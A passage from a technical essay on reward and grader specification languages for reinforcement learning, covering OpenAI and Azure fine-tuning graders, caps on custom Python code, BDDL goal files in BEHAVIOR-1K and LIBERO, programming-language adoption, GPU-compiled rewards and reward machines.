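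Rice's theorem doesn't cover code with a fixed time limit, because a tool could run the code on every possible answer up to some length. But there are about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ possible answers of 1,000 ordinary keyboard characters, so this check is possible only in theory. Nobody would train on the hash grader, though, and many ordinary Python graders are easier to analyse.

OpenAI lets users test a grader on a sample answer before training. It lists Python runtime errors among the problems this test can report. In the example above, a test on one misspelled name would return 0.47 but would not show the tie at 0.5.

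### Python was on the way from the start

OpenAI was already considering Python graders when it previewed its reinforcement fine-tuning service, so it did not resist Python and later give in. In the December 2024 preview livestream, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, an employee described a collection of graders that "pretty effectively cover the space of possible intents". Moments later, the presenters said they hoped to let users define their own, perhaps by uploading a Python file. The service opened to verified organisations the following May, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*. The version label on the Python environment is 2025-05-08, and Greenblatt was describing Python graders about a month after the opening.

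Microsoft sold the same kind of training through its Azure cloud, with nearly the same grader format, but added Python later. Its changes are easier to follow:

| Date | What customers could use on Azure |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reinforcement fine-tuning enters public preview |
| July 2025 | String checks, text similarity and model graders; multigraders can combine only the first two |
| 1 August 2025 | A Python grader, in preview, for evaluating models |
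| 28 August 2025 | Model graders inside multigraders |
| 10 September 2025 | The Python grader inside training jobs |
| May 2026 | Python as a standard option, plus a preview of graders that run on a remote server |

The July entry comes from Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, which lists no Python grader. By June 2026, Microsoft's programming reference *Validate a grader* included one and allowed it inside a multigrader. Microsoft had added it less than four months after the preview. Multigraders still couldn't contain each other, but that cap had barely restricted anyone.

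The announcements give brief reasons for supporting Python. Lee (2025) said in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* that Python could inspect particular parts of a response, such as its structure or its use of tools. When training jobs began to support Python, Muralidharan (2025) recommended it "for predictable tasks" in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft's later manual, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, advises using code when scoring must be deterministic, because language models can score the same answer differently each time.

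That is a good reason to prefer code to a language model, but string checks and similarity scores are deterministic too. A puzzle in the same manual provides a better argument for Python. The model has to put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100, and the reference solution is

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 * 9 = 100.

Grading the puzzle properly requires doing the arithmetic. Another correct solution is 1 * 2 * 3 - 4 * 5 + 6 * 7 + 8 * 9 = 100, but a string check against the reference would give it 0. The similarity ratio from the name example would give it 0.87, and would give 0.97 to a wrong answer that uses only plus signs and adds up to 45.

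Code can also be wrong. OpenAI's sample Python function ignores punctuation when it compares texts, so if reused for this puzzle, it would give full marks to every choice of signs.

The puzzle needs only a small piece of code that checks the digits and the sum and returns yes or no. A multigrader could then set the score for a correct equation. Microsoft's format allows this arrangement, but a customer can just as easily have Python compute the whole grade.

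### After Python, a remote server

Some customers wanted more than Python under resource limits. Greenblatt listed what OpenAI's service still couldn't do, including grading by people, using another company's models as graders, combining code with a language model in one function, and running code that needed a bigger environment than the sandbox. An alignment researcher could reasonably want any of these.

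A remote grader makes most of them possible at once. The platform sends each answer to a server that the customer runs, which returns a score. Microsoft's manual recommends the preview version of its remote grader when grading needs access to ground truth or when customers want to write the grader in another language. OpenAI tested a similar feature in a beta, where training could call a customer's own reward server after each completed attempt at a task (AI Engineer, 2025).

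A remote server also avoids the sandbox's limits on code size, time and memory. The platform no longer has any source code to analyse, and the customer could change the reward halfway through training. The limits probably lasted as long as they did because they protected the company paying for the computers. Once the customer pays for the computer that runs the grader, the platform has much less reason to limit the grader's memory.

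### OpenAI closes the service

OpenAI is now retiring the graders together with the services they belong to. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the timetable:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
- From 2 July, organisations also needed to have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 23 October, OpenAI was due to shut down o4-mini, the only model generally available for reinforcement fine-tuning.
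- On 31 October, existing projects on its Evals platform, which used the same graders for testing models, were due to become read-only. The platform itself was due to close on 30 November.
- From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to create a fine-tuning job.

OpenAI told developers in an email that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). This stated reason for the closure is unrelated to how customers write rewards. The decision also covers supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers and needs no grader. OpenAI is closing declarative and Python graders together, so the closure isn't evidence of which kind customers preferred.

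Usage figures would be more informative, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft seems to have published any. The language met the standard set out earlier, even with Python available, if most customers used string checks and formulas, but it failed if most wrote the whole grade in Python.

### Why a cap gives way

Every request in this history was reasonable. Comparing 1 with 1.0, checking a sum, reading a chemical formula and asking a human expert are all things a careful designer might need. Problems appear only when the exceptions add up. Suppose each new feature defeats the analyser, and a random 5 percent of specifications use it. After 14 such features, the share of specifications that use at least one is

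1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent.

If a restricted reward language allowed enough exceptions, most specifications would use at least one and be beyond analysis, even if 95 percent of them avoided any given exception. The same projects would probably use several exceptions, which would slow the decline in the share of specifications that can be analyzed. A single feature as general as Python could also cause the whole decline at once.

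When the tool's owner refuses a request, a particular customer complains or leaves and the owner loses money, whereas accepting it slightly reduces the tool's ability to analyse rewards for every user, and few of them notice. The owner also has to design, document and maintain each narrow operator, while a Python grader needs only one sandbox to satisfy dozens of requests.

OpenAI and Microsoft had another reason not to refuse Python. Their manuals describe ways to validate a configuration and run it on samples, but no tool that calculates how much reward a wrong email can get. Adding Python therefore broke nothing that customers were using. A cap should be easier to defend when people rely on an analysis that would stop working without the cap. The owners of some other languages have refused popular features for years despite commercial pressure.

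### A rule for spending the budget

A cap with no exceptions would have stopped Microsoft's customers from grading the arithmetic puzzle properly. A better cap would let designers use some general-purpose code without asking, as long as the formula keeps control of most of the reward. To apply it, a tool needs to measure how much the code controls. Let R be the combined grade, x the results of the built-in graders and c the results of the custom code. The code's influence is

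influence = max over x of [ max over c of R(x, c) − min over c of R(x, c) ].

If the custom code returns a number from 0 to 1 and everything else stays the same, it can change the grade by at most 0.1 in `0.8 * email + 0.1 * name + 0.1 * custom`. In `email * custom`, it can change the grade by as much as 1, because the code decides the entire grade when the email is right. A list of weights would not show this.

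The number of yes-or-no results that code can supply needs its own cap. The standard set out earlier lets code supply these predicates freely, but ten of them, weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1024, can together reproduce any Python reward between 0 and 1 to within about a thousandth, even though each looks harmless on its own. Four predicates, by contrast, can produce at most 16 different grades.

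For rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule could be:

1. A specification may use up to four new yes-or-no functions, plus new numerical functions with a combined influence of at most 0.2.
2. Functions from a shared, reviewed library don't count towards either cap.
3. Short experiments may exceed the caps, but a long training run over budget needs the audit and independent approval described earlier.
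4. The owner reconsiders the caps once a year, with all the requests together, and first reports how many existing specifications would lose which checks.
5. When several teams have written the same function, the owner adds a reviewed version to the library.

The numbers 4 and 0.2 are guesses. An owner could replace them by collecting existing rewards and choosing caps that about nine in ten already meet. The yearly review is meant to correct the imbalance in burdens, because considering 14 requests together shows the total loss, which is harder to see in 14 separate decisions. The library lets users get what they need without raising the cap. In the arithmetic puzzle, a team would use one of its allowed predicates for a function that checks the equation. If other teams kept writing similar functions, it would eventually no longer count toward the cap.

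Designers could still get around the rule by merging functions, which works against any limit on their number, or by moving part of the reward into the code that prepares the data. An owner should therefore also track the size of custom functions.

As an easy first test, OpenAI and Microsoft could take a random sample of Python graders from any grader configurations they have kept. They could count how many could be replaced by the built-in types and a formula, how many need only a yes-or-no function, and how many need code to set the amounts. If the last group is large, a cap of 0.2 is unrealistic.

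A proper trial would randomly assign teams to the budget or to unrestricted Python, give them the same tasks, and have experts judge the trained models without knowing which reward produced them. The budget works if its teams' models are about as good as the Python teams' or better, the tool catches errors that the Python teams miss, and most long runs still fit within the original caps after two years. The budget has failed if the owner raises the caps at every review or approvals become automatic.

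## Where has a restricted task language become standard in reinforcement learning?

The clearest case is robot simulation. BEHAVIOR-1K and LIBERO, two benchmarks for robots that handle objects, both define success in a small logical language called the Behavior Domain Definition Language (BDDL). Researchers have built on BDDL since 2021, although anyone with a simulator's source code could have written the same tests in Python.

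Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people what they wanted robots to do for them, then chose 1,000 activities for the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, mostly the most popular ones. Laypeople wrote the activity definitions in BDDL. Five experienced annotators checked a sample of the benchmark's annotations and approved more than 96 percent of the sample.

### A chore written in BDDL

In an example from Stanford, where the language originated, a robot has to clean a small pool in a garage. Every name in the original file includes a code from WordNet, a dictionary database, to show which sense of the word applies. Without those codes, the file comes down to this:

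```
(:objects  pool  floor  scrub_brush  shelf  detergent  sink  agent)

(:init
    (stained pool)               (ontop pool floor)
    (ontop scrub_brush floor)    (ontop detergent floor)
    (ontop agent floor)          (inroom floor garage)
    (inroom shelf garage)        (inroom sink storage_room))

(:goal
    (and (ontop pool floor)
         (not (stained pool))
         (ontop scrub_brush shelf)
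         (ontop detergent floor)))
```

The first part lists the objects, including the robot (`agent`). The second gives the predicates that are true at the start, and the third gives the condition for success.

By comparing the last two parts, a tool can detect that two of the four goal conditions, the pool and the detergent being on the floor, are true before the robot moves. The robot only has to remove the stain, put the brush on the shelf, and make sure the pool and the detergent end up on the floor.

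The goal doesn't mention the sink or require the robot to use the detergent. BDDL describes only the final state, so the robot can remove the stain in any way the simulator allows. It would still succeed if it knocked over everything else in the garage.

Goals can also cover groups of objects. One chore in Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Tasks* has four gift baskets and four each of candles, cheeses, cookies and bows. An operator called `forpairs` matches the baskets with the candles one to one, in any of 24 ways, and the goal repeats this for the other three items. Four short clauses therefore accept 24⁴, or 331,776, different arrangements.

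### How the simulator checks the goal

1. The software reads the file and sets up the scene. For `(ontop scrub_brush floor)`, it looks for a spot on the floor where the brush can rest.
2. It links each name in the file to an object in the simulator.
3. It turns the goal into a tree, with `and` at the top and the predicates at the ends of the branches.
4. After every simulator step, it calls the simulator's function for each predicate and combines the answers.

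If the robot has cleaned the pool but is still holding the brush, only the third of the four conditions is false, so the goal is false. The goal becomes true on the step when the brush comes to rest on the shelf.

The predicates are implemented in ordinary code. To run BDDL tasks in a new simulator, a programmer has to write code for each predicate, both to put an object into a state and to check whether it is in that state. In OmniGibson, the simulator for BEHAVIOR-1K, an object warms up when it is next to a heat source that is switched on, and the benchmark's database stores the temperature at which an apple counts as cooked. Someone who reads `(cooked apple)` sees neither the heating rule nor the temperature threshold, and a bad threshold would cause the same kind of error as the faulty `entered_goal_room` check described earlier.

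Many tasks share the same predicates, so a mistake in `ontop` would affect a large number of chores, but a single correction would fix all of them. Sharing also makes it easier to keep measurement separate from the specification. Someone who writes one Python reward gains little from declaring a predicate first, but the code for `ontop` has to be written only once for a thousand chores.

The separation also made it possible to change simulators without changing the language. An earlier version of the benchmark, with 100 activities, ran in iGibson 2.0. When Li and colleagues moved to OmniGibson, they kept the language and replaced the code underneath. Bonsai's customers could not do the same when Microsoft closed the only compiler for Inkling.

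Each file also lists the predicates its activity needs, so a tool can check a thousand activities at once to see which ones a given simulator could run. Li and colleagues found that Habitat 2.0, another household simulator, could support only 23 percent of the activities, and that more than half need fluids, cloth or other materials that are hard to simulate.

Some problems appear only when the simulator tries to build the scene. According to Stanford, the build can fail because a house lacks the right room, no suitable object is available, or an object is too big for the location specified in the file.

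### LIBERO and its forty goals

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses BDDL files for shorter tasks, mostly on a table or a kitchen counter. Its 130 tasks were created from templates based on descriptions of everyday human activities. Each goal is a list of predicates, such as `On(bowl, plate)` or `Open(drawer)`, that must all be true.

Liu and colleagues also treat the goal as the reward. They replace the usual reward function with a function g, which is 1 when the goal is true and 0 otherwise, and the robot's aim is to maximise the expected value of

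g(s₁) + g(s₂) + … + g(s_H),

where sₜ is the state at step t and H is the maximum number of steps. The simulation stops when the goal becomes true, so the total is either 0 or 1. This is a reward machine with two states, *not yet* and *done*, and no loop in it can earn anything.

Such a machine could not express the coffee task, which needs three states. This matters less for robots that move objects, because the state of the objects often shows what has already happened. For example, if a full cup is on the office desk, somebody must have brought it there.

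The goals are simple enough to compare by program. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, parsed the files for the four sets of ten tasks, called suites, on which most robots are tested:

| Suite | Scenes | Goals in the ten files | What the robot needs the instruction for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | `On(bowl, plate)`, ten times | Which of two identical bowls to move |
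| Object | 10 | `In(x, basket)`, ten times | Which object is x |
| Goal | 1 | Ten different goals | What to do |
| Long | 9 | Ten different goals, nine with several predicates | Very little, because the scene nearly settles it |

So a robot can score well on Spatial by understanding only the part of the instruction that identifies the bowl. Trinh and colleagues studied a robot model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When they changed the object names in that reasoning, success fell by 19.3 percentage points on the Goal suite but only 4.7 on Long, which fits the table.

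A robot may also have memorised what to do in each scene. LIBERO-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, tests this by assigning a new task in a familiar scene. The robot model π₀.₅, which learned LIBERO from demonstrations, succeeded in only 0.75 percent of these episodes.

The parse also shows where an instruction and its goal differ. For "put both moka pots on the stove", the goal as Trinh and colleagues print it has a third condition, that the stove is on. This makes little difference if the stove is on from the start, but otherwise a robot that follows the instruction exactly will fail. The initial conditions in the same file should show whether the stove starts on, so a checker could flag every task whose goal includes an unstated condition that isn't already met.

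A patient reader could find such things in forty tasks without a restricted language, by comparing the Python functions. But the reader would first have to work out whether two differently written functions test the same condition, and no program can do that in general.

### Who writes the tasks?

BDDL's simplicity let Li and colleagues recruit people who couldn't have written a simulator. Ludii, the board game language, attracted similar contributors. Soemers and colleagues attribute much of the growth of its library, now more than 1,400 games, to how easy the language is to read and write. They contrast it with the Stanford Game Description Language, which is also restricted but takes considerable expertise to use and needs long files for many interesting games.

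In Ludii, the rule that ends noughts and crosses takes one line:

```
(end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))
```

In Ludii, an author doesn't have to write that players take turns or that the game is a draw when nobody can move, because these are the defaults. The rule for winning also gives a learning agent most of its reward, since training software can assign 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Board games have an agreed result, so Ludii has never needed a way to express a goal like "drive smoothly but don't be late". Its library is good evidence that people will write in a restricted language, but weaker evidence that they would use one to write difficult rewards.

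In XLand, a simulated 3D playground that DeepMind described in 2021, software generated both the worlds and the goals. Each goal combines predicates, such as holding an object or standing near one, using *and*, *or* and *not*. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is true. DeepMind reported that each agent in the final generation had trained on about 3.4 million different tasks.

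This would be much harder in Python, because a random combination of predicates is nearly always a valid goal, whereas a random string of Python rarely runs. Some valid goals are impossible and others are already met at the start, so DeepMind also had to select tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose tasks. One part of the system, "Bob", writes a program that controls the robot. The other, "Alice", reads Bob's code and invents practice tasks that the program can't yet do. Alice builds each task by calling functions such as `goal_on`, which adds an *On* predicate to the goal. Alice can use only six kinds of predicate: the five in LIBERO's four suites and one for turning the stove off.

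Because the goals are data, software can check Alice's tasks before Bob practises on them. At least 10 of 12 generated starting positions must produce a valid scene, and Bob's current program must fail at least one of five trials. The task must also differ from every test task in its objects, goal or steps. In the Spatial suite, where these are always the same, it must differ in its layout.

Yoo and colleagues let Bob perfect its program on one task from each suite, and tested it on the other nine. These are the results for ASPIRE, one of the four versions of Bob they tried:

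| Practice tasks | Average success on the other nine tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Random | 27.8% |
| Chosen by Alice | 69.6% |

The language made new tasks easy to produce, but most of the gain came from choosing them well. Bob improved by rewriting its program, so this wasn't reinforcement learning. The same generator could still supply tasks for reinforcement learning, because every goal comes with a test that returns 0 or 1.

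### Pressure to check more than the final state

A description of the final state leaves out much that people care about. Researchers have extended LIBERO's goals in at least five ways in just over a year.

The smallest change is to add predicates. *Beyond Success* (2025) introduced LIBERO-Elegant, a set of eight tasks whose goals can include `IsPreciselyOn` and `PositionUnchanged`. `PositionUnchanged` lets a task fail if the robot bumps into something it should have left alone. To check this, the code behind the predicate must store the object's earlier position, which the goal language cannot do.

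*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) extended BDDL itself with explicit physical safety constraints. Yoo and colleagues added order, so some of Alice's tasks have two goals that the robot must reach in the order written. *STeP* (2026), which specifies robot behaviour in signal temporal logic, came with LIBERO-Constrained, a set of 49 pairs of a task and a constraint. The constraints are spatial in 23 pairs, such as keeping out of a region, logical in 8, temporal in 11, such as waiting or meeting a deadline, and of several kinds in 7.

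LIBERO-Agent went furthest. Diao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Agent*, built it to test general-purpose AI agents as robot controllers. Its main suite has 30 tasks, and programs called evaluators, which the agent cannot see, judge the results. Some evaluators check only the final state, as LIBERO does. For example, one cooking task has five conditions that the agent can satisfy in any order. At least seven of the 30 tasks also depend on what happened along the way:

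- In one task, the agent has to find the heaviest of three identical-looking mugs and put it in a green bin. The evaluator also requires evidence that the agent lifted all three. Otherwise, an agent that picked a mug at random would pass a third of the time.
- Another task requires exactly two pours from a bottle of tomato sauce. The evaluator counts the pours and rejects a third.
- In a third, the agent rearranges three bowls, and none of them may touch the table at any point.

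These requirements need general-purpose code only for measurement. For the sauce, a reward machine would need states for zero, one and two pours, a state for success, and a trap state for a third pour. For the mugs, eight states could record which ones the agent has lifted, and a ninth would mean success. If a bowl touched the table, the machine would enter a trap state. Detecting a pour needs code because the evaluator checks the bottle's height, tilt and position.

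Even the most technical check, whether a test tube has been inserted correctly, has a simple form. The agent has to leave the tube within 18 mm of the right position, at the right height, nearly vertical and nearly still. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines could state these fixed limits on measurements directly. The limits are also easy to review when written out this way. For example, a reviewer can see that the condition for being vertical uses an absolute value, so on its own it would accept an upside-down tube.

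This pressure is therefore mostly for memory, which automata and temporal logic can provide. LIBERO's original goal format proved too narrow for users' needs within about three years, but a somewhat richer restricted language could meet those needs.

### Is the goal also the reward?

A language for success conditions has to meet fewer requirements than a reward language. A test at the end of an episode doesn't have to help the robot learn, and practitioners don't need to adjust it repeatedly to make training work.

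For much of LIBERO's history, its goals did only the easier job of grading results. Liu and colleagues defined the goal as the reward but considered reinforcement learning from such a sparse signal too difficult. They instead recorded 50 human demonstrations of each task and trained robots to imitate them, which requires no reward. Reinforcement learning has had limited success on BEHAVIOR-1K too. Li and colleagues found that the algorithms they tested needed a lot of built-in knowledge about the task to solve even a single activity.

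More recently, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did train directly on LIBERO's goals in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. They started with an open-weight model that reasons in text about camera images and gave it no demonstrations. Each episode earned a reward of 1 if the simulator reported success by the end and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6 to 74.4 percent. They tested two OpenAI models under the same conditions, and the better one, GPT-6 Astra, reached 80.6 percent at its highest reasoning setting. After further training on two tasks in another simulator, their own model succeeded in 60 percent of trials on a real two-armed robot.

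The sparse reward made early training difficult because Tang and colleagues used GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, a group of eight contains at least one success in about 15 percent of cases. At 0.4 percent, the model's initial success rate on the Long suite, that falls to about 3 percent. They therefore trained on the other three suites first, without changing the reward. By the time they added the Long suite, the model already succeeded on 39 percent of Long episodes.

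Researchers disagree about when a sparse reward is enough. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) argues that it works when the robot starts with at least a few demonstrations, and uses dense rewards from the simulator because its robot has none. Tang and colleagues had no demonstrations either, but their model succeeded occasionally from the start, and that may matter more than having demonstrations. If so, dense rewards should become less necessary as starting models improve.

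*World-Value-Action Model* (2026) directly compared a hand-written dense reward with a sparse reward for success alone, using each to retrain the part of a robot model that judges how promising a plan is. The robot averaged 98.1 percent on LIBERO with the dense reward and 98.4 percent with the sparse one. It scored 96.4 percent without any planning, so the comparison gives little evidence about robots that start with no skill.

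Other projects add a neural network. *DenseReward* (2026) keeps the simulator's success signal and adds a learned score for progress:

reward = α · success + β · progress.

Its designers scale the progress scores so that their total over an episode is comparable with the reward for success. This fails the check applied earlier to the robot carrying a cup, because an unfinished episode could earn about as much as a finished one. Training still worked as well as, or better than, training with the success reward alone. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a network to estimate, partway through an episode, how likely the robot is to succeed. The network learns from successes and failures, so the goal influences the reward, but the network's estimates determine the amounts.

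*ReCal-VLA* (2026) does part of its training inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras would see. There are no simulated objects against which to check `On(bowl, plate)`, so a second network judges success from the images. Its yes-or-no answer counts as a predicate under the standard set out earlier, but if *success* is the only predicate, there is nothing left to specify in the restricted language.

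These projects add networks partly because LIBERO's goals contain so little that can be used to build a dense reward. A goal with several conditions could give partial credit without any new code. Rewarding the number of true conditions at each step would be a mistake in the pool task, because an idle robot would receive 2 every step. It works better to reward changes, giving 1 when a condition becomes true and −1 when it stops being true. The robot can then receive at most 2 in total, and gains nothing by moving the brush on and off the shelf. But 31 of the 40 LIBERO goals consist of a single predicate, so the robot would get no credit for reaching towards the bowl or picking it up. Rewarding those actions requires a measured distance or a predicate for grasping, and LIBERO's goals have neither.

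Most people who train robots on LIBERO probably chose it for its finished tasks, demonstrations and published results to compare with, rather than for BDDL, the language of its goal files. The extensions are better evidence of what people want from such a language, because their developers had to choose how to state new requirements. Several kept predicates and added to them, even though they could have written the whole test in Python.

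## What makes programmers accept a restricted language?

Programmers seldom choose a language for the guarantees it offers. *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) examined these choices using several surveys and two databases, one of 590,000 projects and another of more than 200,000 from SourceForge, then the main site for open-source software. In one survey, 1,679 people, 92 percent of them professional programmers, rated how much each of 14 factors had influenced their choice of language for their latest project. Asking about one real project discouraged people from describing ideals they don't act on.

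Open-source libraries had the most influence on survey respondents' choice of language, with more than 60 percent giving them medium or strong weight. The next four factors were existing code, whether the group already used the language, how well the respondent knew it, and how well the team knew it. Performance was sixth, safety and correctness tenth, and simplicity last at 25 percent. A new restricted reward language offers correctness and perhaps simplicity, but it starts without libraries, existing code or users.

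Reluctance to learn a new notation seems to matter less, since about a fifth of the respondents had learned their project's main language while working on it. But Meyerovich and Rabkin also found that programmers liked languages they considered expressive. In a separate survey, enjoying a language had a correlation of 0.76 with finding it expressive, but only 0.38 with saying it had strong static types, which let a compiler reject some errors before a program runs. Of 96 professionals taking an online course, 62 percent saw the value of unit tests, but only 36 percent saw the value of static types. The course used Ruby, which has no static types, so these professionals may have been unusually sceptical.

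Yet some restricted languages are very popular. HTML and CSS, which describe the content and appearance of web pages, were among the three most used languages in the larger database, and SQL, for querying databases, was in the top 20. This is probably because browsers read HTML and CSS, and most large databases read SQL, so programmers who want to use a browser or database have to write in its language.

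Newer survey results are mostly similar. JetBrains' *When Escape Routes Become Toll Roads* (2026) analysed 8,837 responses and found that project requirements were the most common reason for changing languages, and that libraries strongly attracted people to Python. People moved to Kotlin, however, for its modern features and because they found it nicer to work with. JetBrains makes Kotlin, so it has an interest in that finding. Kotlin programs can also call Java libraries, so a Java programmer who switches gives up very little.

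TypeScript offers a similar compromise. It adds static types to JavaScript, keeps access to JavaScript's libraries, and lets a programmer switch off the checks for any value by giving it the type `any`. According to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, after its number of contributors grew by 66 percent in a year. GitHub attributes this partly to web frameworks that start new projects in TypeScript by default. Python remained dominant for AI work.

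These studies suggest that programmers will accept restrictions that don't take away their libraries, particularly when somebody else has made the restricted language the default. When a restriction does take something away, programmers need another reason to accept it, which could be faster simulation, faster learning, access to a platform or fear of expensive errors. The studies cover programmers in general, and reinforcement learning researchers may differ.

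### Faster simulation

A graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once. NVIDIA researchers reported in 2021 that Isaac Gym, a forerunner of Isaac Lab, trained robots 100 to 1,000 times as fast as systems that ran the simulation on a CPU. Craftax-Classic, a 2024 JAX rewrite of a survival game, runs up to 250 times as fast as the Python original. These figures cover the whole simulation, and the reward is only a small part of it.

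A slow reward function can still offset the speedup from running the simulation on a graphics processor. Suppose the processor advances 4,096 robots by one step in 5 milliseconds, and an ordinary Python function then calculates their rewards one at a time, taking 5 microseconds for each. The rewards add about 20 milliseconds, so each step takes about five times as long. Programmers who want the full speed have to move the reward calculation onto the graphics processor too.

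JAX compiles numerical Python code for graphics processors. It runs a function once with placeholders instead of numbers, records the operations, and compiles the recording. This imposes the constraints on programming style that Soemers and colleagues mention:

- An ordinary `if` or `while` cannot depend on the simulator's values, because a placeholder has no value to test. The programmer has to use JAX's own operations for choosing and looping.
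- A function cannot change an array in place. It has to return a new one.
- The size of an array cannot depend on the data in it.

TorchScript, the equivalent in the PyTorch library, reads the source code instead. It allows `if` and `while`, but a variable generally has to keep the same type, and it doesn't support most Python libraries. NVIDIA's sample tasks for Isaac Gym used TorchScript for their reward functions.

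In JAX, the coffee reward might look like this:

```python
def reward(x, y, stage):
    got_coffee = (stage == 0) & (x == 3) & (y == 6)
    delivered = (stage == 1) & (x == 4) & (y == 4)
    return jnp.where(delivered, 1.0, 0.0), stage + got_coffee + delivered
```

The function does the same arithmetic for every robot, whether or not the robot has coffee, which suits a processor that applies one instruction to many numbers at once. It is also slightly easier to analyze. The Python version changed `stage` inside a dictionary, while this one takes `stage` as an argument and returns it, so a reader can see all the state the reward keeps.

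JAX's rules don't make it any easier to establish what a reward means. JAX exists largely to run neural networks, and a network with a million weights satisfies every rule on the list. The grader described earlier, which rewards only an answer with a particular digital fingerprint, would satisfy them too if someone rewrote its calculation for arrays. JAX even has a loop that runs until a condition becomes false, with no limit on the number of rounds. The compiler needs the operations and the sizes of the arrays, but it can compile a reward function without determining which behaviour would score highest.

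Both systems also have escape hatches. JAX can call ordinary Python in the middle of a compiled function, and TorchScript lets programmers mark functions that it should not compile. These calls are slow, which discourages people from using them at every step. The slowness is a better deterrent than a warning in a manual, but it would stop working if Python became fast.

In 2023, PyTorch introduced `torch.compile`, which accepts ordinary Python, compiles the parts it can, and runs the rest as before. Programmers who had accepted TorchScript's restrictions for speed could now get much of that speed without them, and PyTorch's developers have since deprecated TorchScript. A better compiler can therefore remove the incentive to accept a restricted language for its speed.

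Companies that make simulators could encourage programmers to write rewards that a tool can analyse, by making those rewards run faster. A reward machine is easy to run on a graphics processor because it is a table. The processor can look up the coffee machine's eight entries for thousands of robots at once. NVIDIA, for instance, could offer a fast built-in path for such tables and for weighted sums of standard measurements. NVIDIA would have to build and maintain this path, and users would have to rewrite their rewards to use it. The path would attract users only if it were noticeably faster than compiled Python, and for a simple reward it may not be.

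### Faster learning

Reward machines can also reduce the amount of experience an agent needs because, as described earlier, an agent that enters the office without coffee can also learn what it would have earned with coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After each real step, the software adds a training record for each of the machine's other states. This requires no simulation, because the agent's movement doesn't depend on the machine's state.

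The learner stores a value Q(s, u, a) for each position s, machine state u and action a. After each record it makes the update

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ],

where r is the reward, s′ and u′ are the new position and machine state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and α is the learning rate. When the task ends, the term with the maximum drops out. Suppose the agent, without coffee, moves down from (4, 5) into the office. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the added record raises the value of making that move with coffee to 0.5. If the agent later moves from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, another added record raises the value of that move with coffee to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. By the time the agent first finds the coffee machine, it may already know the way to the office.

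The baselines used the same learning algorithms without the added records and were also told the machine's current state, so the comparison isolates the effect of reusing experience. The method beat them in every experiment. These included four errands in the office, ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, and ten tasks in which the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. The gap was largest when one agent had to learn several tasks, because it could learn about all of them from a single step. *About Time* (2025) extends the idea to reward machines with deadlines by also varying their clock readings. In a taxi task and on a slippery grid, the extra records led to higher rewards and shorter episodes.

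Processing the extra records takes time. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured these average running times:

| Task | Baseline | With reused experience |
|---|---|---|
| Office, one errand | 2.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Office, four errands | 2.9 s | 32.1 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min |
| Coloured balls, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h |
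| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h |
| Running robot, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h |
| Running robot, one long run | 7.1 h | 7.4 h |

This is a good trade on a real robot, where every step takes time and wears out the motors. It is less attractive in a simulator that produces millions of steps a second. The experiments also leave out the alternative that practitioners would most likely use, a dense reward written by hand in Python.

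The method needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen under a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), because the agent moved down without coffee and might have done something else with it. Q-learning can handle this. PPO, which is popular for simulated robots, and GRPO, which many people use for language models, are designed to learn from actions that the policy being trained recently chose in the recorded situation. Many of the people with the largest training budgets therefore can't use the method without changing their learning algorithm.

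Reusing experience also doesn't require the analysable kind of reward machine. It made the biggest difference in the running robot's lap task, where the agent received a small penalty at each step that depended on how hard it pushed its joints. Because this made the reward depend on the robot's raw actions, the machine was not a *simple* one, the kind for which a tool can calculate the maximum reward. A programmer could even reuse experience with the JAX function above by calling it for each possible value of `stage`. The method needs a short, declared list of what the reward's memory can hold, but the rest of the reward can be written in Python.

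One of the other methods does depend on a simple machine. It turns the ceilings on the machine's future reward, 0.9 before the coffee and 1 after it, into a dense reward. If Φ(u) is minus the ceiling for state u, the agent receives an extra γ · Φ(u′) − Φ(u) at every step. This is 0.09 for a step without coffee and 0.1 for a step with it, so having coffee immediately becomes slightly more rewarding. A known theorem guarantees that extra rewards of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. Many practitioners want an automatic dense reward, but this one helped only in the grids, not with the moving balls or the running robot.

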